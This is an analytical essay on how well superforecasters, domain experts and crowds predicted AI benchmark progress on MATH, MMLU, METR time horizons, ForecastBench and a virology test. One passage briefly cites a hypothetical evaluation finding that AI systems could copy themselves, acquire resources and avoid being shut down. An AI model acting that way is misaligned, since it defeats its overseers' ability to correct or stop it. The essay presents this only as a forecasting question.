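The Hypermind forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt published his numbers and reasoning, so the crowd had more information than he did. Steinhardt thinks the crowd scored better than he did on MATH, because its range was narrower and still contained the outcome. On MMLU, the outcome was far outside the crowd's range, as it had been the previous year.

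He had warned in July that Hypermind's MMLU forecast looked too low. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. It scored 75.0% on those, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. A system as good as the better of the two on every part would have scored about

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%.

Hypermind's median forecast at the time was 72.5%, so the crowd expected another year of research to produce a lower score than combining two existing models would. By October, Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%.

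After its first miss, the crowd expected faster progress on MATH but not on MMLU. In 2021 its forecasts implied gains of 8 points on MATH and 6 on MMLU between June 2022 and June 2023. In July 2022, when the starting scores were known, its forecasts for the same period implied gains of 14 points on MATH and 5 on MMLU. Both scores rose by about 19 points.

After the miss on MATH, the crowd expected faster progress, but still too little. On MMLU it started from the new, higher score but expected slightly slower progress than before, even though it had just underestimated a year of progress on that benchmark. A record of 67.5% still left plenty of room for improvement, though it's reasonable to expect gains to slow after a jump. Some forecasts may also have been out of date. A commenter asked whether the 2022 results still included predictions from the previous year that nobody had updated,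 which would have held the medians down.

Lifland is a clearer case of a generalist who changed his mind. After Minerva, he moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, and wrote that Minerva's result should make him trust his scepticism less. AI systems reached gold level in 2025, so his revision removed 14 years of a 22-year error.

### What the Metaculus result adds

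Metaculus did well in 2023, but it had no earlier forecasts in this series, so its result can't show whether a crowd learns from its mistakes. Its question on MATH, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), opened on 4 July 2022, days after Minerva's result, so everyone who answered it could start from a record of 50%. The question had attracted 60 forecasters by the time it closed in 2025, but probably had fewer in its first two weeks, when Steinhardt consulted it.

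The second round was also easier. A forecast of no change on MATH would have been 43 points too low in the first round and 19 in the second. The smaller errors in 2023 are therefore partly due to scores rising less, not just to better judgement.

Metaculus's wider record on AI is less impressive. A 2023 analysis from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, covers 111 AI questions on the site, 69 of which had clear answers by June of that year. It cites an earlier study of 64 questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. Another study found that Metaculus's Brier score on some AI questions was worse than its average on all subjects. The site's users may have been good at forecasting language benchmarks in particular, or they may have been lucky on two questions.

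### What other researchers expected

Steinhardt's forecasts improved a great deal between 2021 and 2022. In mid-2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach a wide range of milestones, as she had in 2016. Her survey suggests that most of Steinhardt's profession hadn't caught up with him.

According to Planned Obsolescence, the experts' 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, although language abilities arrived sooner than expected and game-playing and robotics later. The experts did worse in 2022. For example, they thought AI would need years to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to answer easily searchable but open-ended questions better than an expert. Cotra and Piper judge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

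These milestones are harder to check than a benchmark score because people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is better than an expert's. Here, Cotra and Piper decided that the milestones had been met. But the essay is a fairly clear case, and predicting that something is years away when it is only months away is a large error. The respondents may have misjudged what AI could already do as much as how fast it would improve. Some people outside OpenAI had seen GPT-4's results long before its release, so the abilities that the survey placed years ahead may partly have existed while researchers were filling it in.

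Steinhardt approached the task differently from his colleagues, so his results don't necessarily show that he understood the field better. He made two forecasts with a group of students, looked up past rates of progress and knew that he would have to explain his errors in public. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he says that he had based his earlier belief that experts were worse than forecasters on hallway conversations, whereas the XPT's experts had given formal predictions with money at stake. He now trusts experts' formal forecasts more than their casual remarks.

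This could also explain some of his own improvement. He formed his 2021 expectations in reaction to other people's numbers but made his 2022 forecasts through an organised exercise. If he had held the same exercise in 2021, he might have noticed how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks and given a wider range for MATH.

Two successful forecasts are also weak evidence that a forecaster is good rather than mediocre. Suppose one person's 80% intervals contain the answer 80% of the time, as they should, and another's contain it only half the time. On two unrelated questions, the first person would get both right 64% of the time and the second 25%, so two hits favour the first by about 2.6 to 1. The evidence in Steinhardt's case is weaker than this, because both outcomes came from GPT-4 and so weren't independent.

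Steinhardt tried to draw his colleagues into the subject with an invited talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), about what researchers should and shouldn't conclude from the failed forecasts. Cotra and Piper looked for advance predictions of MATH and MMLU scores by other machine-learning researchers, but found none comparable to the Hypermind crowd's from 2021. The claim that researchers in general were even further off than the crowd that year therefore rests on Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues and his own unrecorded guess.

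## What reasons each group gave, and whether debate helped

Steinhardt published the reasoning behind his 2022 forecasts, so he could later check which of his guesses had been right. The XPT's participants worked in teams, whose members argued in writing and then summed up their arguments in a "rationale" (Hadshar 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the rationales.

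These documents contain only the forecasters' own accounts of their thinking, and some forecasters may have settled on a number first and looked for a reason afterwards. The passages that Hadshar quotes have a team number but no name, so readers can't tell whether a superforecaster or an expert made a given argument.

Her quotations about technical progress mainly concern inputs to AI, such as training costs and algorithmic efficiency, rather than the four tests that the institute later scored. Anyone who expected these inputs to grow slowly had a reason to expect low scores on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters may have reasoned this way about the tests, but this is an inference.

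Some of the forecasters' numbers were also inconsistent. Hadshar reports that in a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The longer period includes the shorter one, so its probability can't be lower. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. Because the wording of a question can change the answer that much, the reasons people give for an exact figure deserve some scepticism.

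### Starting from old figures

One question asked how cheap computing power would be by the end of 2024. Some forecasters used outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024.

A forecaster can make this mistake even while following a trend. Another question was about AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that was unusually good at classifying pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Participants had to forecast how much more efficiently developers would be able to train such a system by the end of 2024. The latest published figure, from May 2019, was a 44-fold improvement in about seven years.

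One team, quoted by Hadshar, extended that growth over "the 4 years from 2020 to 2024" and got a total factor of 382. But the period from May 2019 to the end of 2024 is about 5.6 years. Over the full period, the same growth gives

44 × 44^(5.6/7) ≈ 900.

The team had a reasonable growth rate, but it started the clock too late and lost more than half of its own forecast.

One team wrote that the cost of the largest training run had been "stuck" at around $10 million for several years, and put Google's PaLM in the same range as AlphaZero, an earlier program that played board games. Another team noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Many forecasters started from a current cost like these and applied what Hadshar calls a modest multiplier. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run in 2023 was $60 million, so the starting figure was too low within about a year.

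Many forecasters may also have overlooked that the question counted models developers never released. Cotra expected secret runs to be the most expensive, at two to eight times the cost of the others, but Hadshar found that the XPT's forecasters did not highlight this possibility. Applying Cotra's multiplier to the superforecasters' median for 2024, $35 million, would have given $70 million to $280 million.

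### Expecting growth to slow

The teams disagreed most about whether fast growth would continue. On ImageNet, some forecasters argued that a 44-fold improvement is hard to sustain and that such rates usually fall back towards the average. Most members of another team assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 16 months.

The superforecasters' median forecasts implied a doubling every 1.6 years (about 19 months) between 2024 and 2030. In December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Epoch AI estimated from past data that the doubling time was nine months. The forecasters who expected a slowdown therefore probably started from a trend that was too slow.

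Some low forecasts had a better justification. One team checked OpenAI's public leaderboard for efficiency and found that nobody had submitted a result. If researchers kept ignoring the leaderboard, the official figure might not change even if training became much more efficient. This is a sound reason for a low answer to that question, but it is little help in predicting how fast AI will improve. The argument would have been much weaker for MATH and MMLU, because leading developers were already competing for records on them.

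The teams that expected low training costs mentioned spending cuts at Meta and Google, doubts about profits, and cheaper chips and better algorithms that would offset the growth of models. Those who expected high costs mentioned competition between rich companies, new revenue from AI products, and the possibility of a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. The $60 million estimate for 2023 supports the second set of arguments in the short run, but doesn't show which of them explains the increase.

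One team argued more carefully against fast growth. In 2018, OpenAI had reported that the computing cost of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The team calculated that at this rate, the largest run in 2021 should have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, far more than any run it knew of. By 2023 or 2024, the largest run would have cost $200 billion, more than even the biggest companies could pay.

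The team was right that growth of tenfold a year couldn't last. But a later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. After rejecting the tenfold trend, some forecasters seem to have predicted close to no growth.

According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups ended the debates expecting the largest training run in 2030 to cost around $100 million to $180 million. To roughly separate the effect of the old starting figure from that of slow growth, we can extend each starting figure to 2030 at the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for spending growth.

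| Starting figure | Cost in 2030 at 34% growth a year | Cost in 2030 at 91% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million in October 2022 | $110 million | $2.0 billion |
| $60 million in 2023 | $470 million | $5.6 billion |

Someone who believed the $10 million figure could reach the groups' final forecasts with growth at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. From $60 million, the same forecasts would require growth of only 8% to 17% a year. The old starting figure therefore made the forecasts look much more consistent with past growth than they were. (Epoch AI's estimates rely on research that came out after the tournament, so the forecasters couldn't have used them.)

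The question stays open until the end of 2030, but the 2023 estimate was already between a third and 60% of the final forecasts. In 2020 Cotra assumed there would be a $1 billion run in 2025. She decided in 2022 that this was less likely, but in 2023 she again expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

### Reading a new method the wrong way

Some teams knew about DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which had recently changed how developers train models. It suggested that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that developers would build smaller models and use less computing power, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Another thought a shortage of text might mean that language systems were "hitting a wall".

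The inference about cost is shaky because the computing power needed for training depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text, so a smaller model trained on much more text can cost just as much. Costs would fall only if developers couldn't find the extra text or didn't want to pay for it.

Chinchilla was a reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster, because developers could get better results from the same budget. The model had already set a record on MMLU. A forecaster could therefore have lowered their training-cost forecast and raised their MMLU forecast for the same reason, while one who treated spending as a measure of progress would have lowered both.

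Other changes of method were much harder to foresee. Reasoning models, for instance, appeared almost two years after the XPT closed but in time to affect the 2024 scores. Nobody could fairly expect an outsider in 2022 to describe them, but a forecaster could still have allowed for some unknown improvement by giving a wider range with a higher upper end.

The teams' arguments about advanced AI suggest that some forecasters treated the need for unknown methods mainly as a reason to expect delay. One of the main arguments Hadshar lists against advanced AI arriving soon is that bigger models may stop improving, so progress will need new breakthroughs. But the new methods that MATH seemed to need arrived in little more than a year. A forecast that depends on a breakthrough should be uncertain, but it should be low only if there is reason to think the breakthrough is far off.

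Both sides also cited earlier forecasts. The sceptics pointed out that predictions of advanced AI have a poor record, and others replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Both claims can be true, because people have long expected machines with general intelligence too soon but had just underestimated MATH and MMLU scores. Those underestimates were more relevant to the benchmark questions.

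### How the groups moved

The forecasts for the cost of a training run in 2030 are the clearest published case of debate changing the groups' views of AI. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's post, citing the tournament's full report, said that the experts lowered their forecasts after the discussion and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The commenter thought the experts' first forecasts were too low and their revised ones much worse.

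If costs do turn out to be high, debate made the superforecasters slightly more accurate and the experts less accurate. It could also have made a combined forecast less accurate, even while bringing the two groups closer together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true cost is $1 billion, and that debate moved the experts from $500 million to $180 million and the superforecasters from $80 million to $100 million. The geometric mean of the two forecasts, a common way to average quantities that differ by large factors, would fall from $200 million to $134 million.

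Not all the experts who lowered their forecasts were experts on AI. Hadshar explains that too few AI specialists answered this question for a separate analysis. About two thirds of the experts who answered worked on AI or on catastrophic risks in general, and the rest came from other fields. A nuclear weapons specialist who had guessed high would have had little reason to resist detailed objections from superforecasters. So the lower forecasts don't show that AI researchers gave up a well-founded view, though some may have.

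### Do superforecasters defer to one another?

A commenter in the same discussion went further and suspected groupthink among the superforecasters, saying that those they had talked to seemed to defer to one another a lot. The commenter added that they would probably learn to do the same in that position, since superforecasters do perform well. This suspicion was an impression from conversations and one set of forecasts. Hadshar mentions the opposite possibility, that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts.

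Changes in the median can't show whether forecasters conformed or kept to their own views, because the median can stay nearly the same in either case. Suppose five superforecasters forecast $20 million, $30 million, $35 million, $80 million and $300 million. The median hardly changes if they all move to within a few million dollars of $35 million, and it doesn't change at all if they all keep their original forecasts.

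Experts changed their training-cost forecasts more than superforecasters did. If deference explains this, the experts deferred more. But they could also have found the other side's arguments convincing, since the case against the 2018 trend was partly correct.

Participants also predicted each other's forecasts on the long-range questions, which provides more indirect evidence. Hadshar reports that both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, but superforecasters were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. She suggests that this could be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

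The experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave forecasts closer to the superforecasters'. The top five AI experts on this measure put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole and 2.13% for superforecasters. These five may have adopted the prevailing view, or people who understand others' reasoning may also be better at judging risks, but five people are too few to tell.

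Deference matters even if it is sensible for each individual, because it makes people's errors more alike. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. About 32 superforecasters answered the training-cost question. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about eight independent forecasters, but with a correlation of 0.5, only about two. Shared sources can produce the same correlation without any deference, for example if everyone reads the same article saying that training costs about $10 million.

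A fair test would show people on some teams only their teammates' numbers and people on other teams only the arguments, then compare each person's forecasts before and after. If forecasts converged as much with numbers alone as with arguments alone, that would be good evidence for the commenter's claim.

### Did debate make the AI forecasts more accurate?

On MATH, the superforecasters improved during the tournament. In the first stage, they gave about a 5% chance to a 2024 score above 55%. The actual score was far higher, and they gave it a 9.3% chance, probably in the final stage. If so, they at least nearly doubled the probability they gave to a score that high, and probably raised it much more.

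Debate may have helped, but so may the news of Minerva's result, which the superforecasters could have read on their own. Separating the two effects would require a group of superforecasters who kept updating their forecasts over the same months but never debated anyone.

After the debates, the experts still gave each of the four AI outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, so any knowledge that made the experts more optimistic had not fully spread to the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary does not compare either group's accuracy before and after the debates.

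Debate can quickly correct a starting figure if someone in the discussion knows the right one, as people did with Minerva's score. It is less useful when nobody is free to share the key fact, or when people disagree about how long growth will last. In such cases, the side with more detailed objections may persuade people without being closer to the truth. MATH and training costs suggest this pattern, but two cases can't establish it.

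### Why the groups did not agree

The organisers expected more agreement than they got, especially about the risk of human extinction. To find out why, they ran a follow-up study with 22 people, some very worried about AI and some very sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's figure was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

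In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and mostly understood the other side's arguments by the end. He rejects the idea that they simply hadn't engaged with each other, and sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

Karger had hoped to trace the disagreement to different predictions for the next few years, which events could then settle. The organisers asked each side which developments by 2030 would change its mind most. Learning the answer to even the best of these questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One reason is that the sceptics thought the most alarming developments were very unlikely. For example, they gave about a 1% chance that a body such as METR would find that AI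 systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%, but because they thought it so unlikely, it adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to their expected estimate.

He thinks the better explanations are different expectations about the more distant future and different views of how fragile the world is. The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 (90% and 88%). Much of their disagreement was about timing, since they were fairly close on the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next 1,000 years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

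This explanation doesn't carry over easily to benchmark scores, which are short-term questions with clear answers. The organisers have also suggested that people look harder for evidence that suits them when the answer is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them soon. They found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If so, the groups should have found it easier to agree about MATH scores than about extinction, but their MATH forecasts still differed.

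Some participants have given a more ordinary explanation in online comments. By the time the superforecasters met the experts, they had been forecasting for months, and the rules no longer required them to join the discussions. One participant recalled losing motivation, another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people on both sides stubborn. These are a few people's recollections, but they fit the benchmark questions better than a clash of worldviews does, because a tired forecaster could easily leave an old MATH forecast unchanged.

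## Did the gap between the groups persist in 2025 and 2026?

In the XPT's 2022 forecasts, made before ChatGPT came out, domain experts gave the actual results on AI questions about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The best source of newer forecasts is LEAP, which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters on the same questions. The two groups' forecasts are now much closer, and on several questions in 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. Few of the questions have answers yet, so there is better evidence that the groups have come to agree than that either has become more accurate.

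### Who answers LEAP's questions

LEAP has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, but not all of them answer every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

Murphy and colleagues sought computer scientists who were highly cited or had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. Only 61 of the 719 on the list completed at least one survey, and the share was even lower in industry, at 57 of 1,640. The team reweighted the answers to match the people it had set out to recruit, and the main conclusions didn't change. But reweighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as an interest in forecasting.

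In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may be part of the reason.

Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. They did not compare accuracy, because too few questions had answers. The categories also don't isolate AI researchers, who are split between two groups because a well-known computer scientist who now works at an AI company counts as industry.

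With about 60 people in a category, a comparison could easily miss real differences. When 61 independent answers are sorted, a 95% interval for the median runs from about the 23rd to the 39th. On whether AI will solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the median answer among all the experts was 60%, with a quarter giving less than 30% and a quarter more than 81%. If computer scientists' answers were spread in the same way, the interval for their median would run from roughly 45% to 72%. A ten-point gap between them and the economists could therefore be real without being statistically significant.

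### Five problems out of fifteen

In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, about five years earlier than the experts expected.

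The institute's summary doesn't include a superforecaster median for 2026. The institute reported only that a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, and that the two groups' forecasts across the whole wave were mostly similar, with the experts expecting more progress where they differed. The superforecasters' median for 2026 was therefore probably close to 14% or lower, but that is a guess, and we can't tell from the result which group did better.

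The miss looks smaller when counted in problems instead of percentages. A reader who commented on the summary explains that the test set had 15 problems. When the survey opened, the best models had each solved one, or 7%. The experts' median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had solved three different problems, so a forecaster who looked only at the 7% record would have underestimated what AI systems could already do collectively.

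With so few problems, a record score also depends partly on luck. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If five equally good models tried, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 22%. The true figure would be lower because real models tend to succeed on the same problems.

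This doesn't excuse the forecast, because the question was about the best score, not the best model's typical ability. The problems change over time, so developers get several chances to set a record, and the question will resolve at 33% or more even if every later score is lower. A good forecaster would have allowed for this. The result is therefore clear evidence that the median expert's forecast was too low, but weaker evidence of how badly the experts misjudged the systems themselves.

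### Three hours and six minutes

The clearest comparison between the groups concerns METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, tests AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%. An 80% horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may need much more or less time.

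In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the wave was 1.5 hours. LEAP also asked when a model would first succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The two doubling-time columns are calculated from these medians, treating each year in the fourth column as the end of that year.

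| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Doubling time this implies for 2026 | Eight-hour tasks | Doubling time this implies after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 93 months |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That horizon already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two medians. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from there, the rate implied by the experts' forecast, it would pass 3.4 hours in about four weeks and reach about 6.6 hours by the end of December.

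This projection is rough, because a big jump in the record can be followed by months without another, and the outcome depends on which models METR measures before the deadline. But the record can't fall unless METR revises it, and more than seven months remained for it to rise. Both groups' medians are more likely to prove too low than too high. Some people may also have answered after 8 May. If so, the medians combine forecasts made with and without knowledge of Mythos, as happened with o3 and FrontierMath in the 2025 survey.

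The difference of 0.1 hours between experts and superforecasters is too small to matter. They disagreed more about eight-hour tasks, which superforecasters expected AI to reach two years earlier than experts did. Both groups' dates imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Forecasters may have good reasons to expect one, but they may also think about dates differently from numbers. Someone might extend a trend to get 3.4 hours this year, but pick a round year, such as 2030, for a milestone that sounds far off.

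### Which group changed its mind

Superforecasters have also raised their general expectations of AI more than experts have. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17.

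In the same wave, the superforecasters' median year for artificial general intelligence was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters therefore no longer consistently expect less of AI than experts do, but forecasts about the distant future can't show that they have become better at predicting benchmark scores.

LEAP's method may have helped narrow the gap. It gives participants background information and past values for each question, whereas some XPT forecasters started from outdated figures. If the experts' advantage in 2022 came partly from following the news, giving everyone the news would have removed that part of it. The superforecasters may also have learned from several years of underestimating AI, or from using the systems themselves. Giving the past values to only half of each group would show how much those values matter.

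Two groups with the same median of 3.5 hours could still give very different probabilities to a horizon of eight hours. The XPT comparison used the probability that each group gave to the actual result, which depends on the upper end of people's forecasts when a score is surprisingly high. The gap between the groups may therefore be wider at the upper end, which has mattered most in the past.

### When will AI match the superforecasters?

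ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters who answered its questions in 2024. LEAP asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports median answers of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

The superforecasters have first-hand experience of forecasting, while LEAP's experts know more about AI, so it isn't obvious whose knowledge should count for more here. Many superforecasters' reasons had little to do with AI getting better at judging world affairs. Some pointed out that the human score would stay fixed while AI systems improved. Others noted that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement. One argued that with new AI systems taking the test every two weeks, one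 would eventually beat the human score by chance.

Another superforecaster, however, expected the last improvements to be very hard, because an AI system would need excellent calibration on many odd kinds of question. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to calling the group "bullish" when many of its members thought an early win would mean little. The objection has some merit, but LEAP asked for a date, and regardless of their reasons, the superforecasters gave the earliest one.

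Opinions outside the panel varied even more. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasted two public predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two.

### The claim of parity

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). It named a system from Cassi AI as the best, with others from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

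ForecastBench's dataset questions come from regularly updated series, such as share prices, and its market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

The institute found no significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), though this doesn't rule out a difference. It says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 human forecasts age.

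Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. It had already said in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that about eight superforecasters answered each question on average, half the minimum it would normally use for a client.

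The working conditions could easily matter. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the published data and found that the superforecasters' average Brier score on their 57 resolved market questions was 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market prices. The superforecasters therefore beat the market by 0.0173, while Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on other questions. To match that margin, the superforecasters would have needed a Brier score about 6% lower. In the Good Judgment Project, teams beat individuals by much more than that, though some of their advantage came from combining forecasts, which ForecastBench already does by taking the median.

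A commenter on the October update made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model's forecast with the median of several people's forecasts is unfair to the model. Both complaints are reasonable, because the median forecast of superforecasters working alone is harder to beat than a typical individual's forecast but probably easier to beat than a team's.

The difference between Cassi and the superforecasters is also much smaller than the uncertainty. If the two sets of questions are treated as independent, Dominus's intervals give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.03 in Cassi's. The 57 human answers are too few to show who is better on market questions.

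### Copying the market

Good Judgment's other main objection is that an AI system may score well on market questions by copying the market. ForecastBench supplies a recent market price with each of these questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and on 26 of 122 questions its forecast matched the price exactly.

Dominus tested how much seeing the price improves forecasts. ForecastBench now reports scores on an index that equals 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. A person who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them. They would have scored higher, at 70.9, by submitting the prices unchanged.

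The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some referred to them in their explanations. They and Cassi's system are the only two of 527 entries that beat the supplied price by enough to pass an ordinary significance test. But about two entries could be expected to pass by luck, and none passes after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two should be tested without that correction because other people had already singled them out. That seems right for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench's designers chose as the human standard from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of the table.

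Changes in the index over time can also mislead. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the market questions in the pool had become harder and the index is tied to their difficulty. AI systems did improve over those months. The best one in April scored 75.8, and Cassi's system would have scored about 81.5 on April's scale.

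Evidence from outside ForecastBench is more favourable to people. The Financial Times found that an AI system predicted decisions about US interest rates about as well as the market did. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and were right, though one correct forecast is little evidence of calibration.

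Metaculus also holds regular contests between AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters chosen for their record. In the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions as the bots (Metaculus, 2026). According to Good Judgment, Metaculus reports that the professionals have led every quarterly contest by a large margin. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) extrapolates from the trend in Metaculus's results and puts the best AI systems at about 31 points in July, compared with 36 for the professionals. These professionals are not necessarily superforecasters in the trademarked sense, but they answered current questions rather than a set from 2024.

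LEAP's question was when AI would win on ForecastBench, so a tie doesn't settle it. If an AI system takes a clear lead before 2028, all three groups will have predicted it too late, though the superforecasters will have been closest. That would be a modest success for the superforecasters, who knew the test well. Some of them had predicted this result while doubting that the test measured what it was supposed to.

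### A virology test that AI had nearly passed

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, according to TIME (2025). Participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on solving problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. AI had reached that milestone by about the time the forecasts were collected.

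*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes both groups as expecting it in about 2030. Its summary doesn't give a separate median for each group, so we can't tell which was closer, but both were wrong by more than five years.

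Much of the forecasters' error was about what AI could already do. SecureBio, which helped to create the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 did better than 75% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. Matching the best team is a harder standard, but AI was far closer to it than the forecasters realised. Nobody had published the scores when they answered, so neither group could have looked them up.

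The experts in this study were mainly specialists in viruses and biosecurity, not AI researchers. Their knowledge could help them judge how hard the test was for people, but not how well a language model would do on it. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether AI researchers forecast better than superforecasters.

### A trial in which AI helped less than expected

AI did better than expected on every test in the XPT, so the results could not separate insight from general optimism. A later study covers a case where AI did worse than expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts of a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit organisation. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use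 AI models from the summer of 2025.

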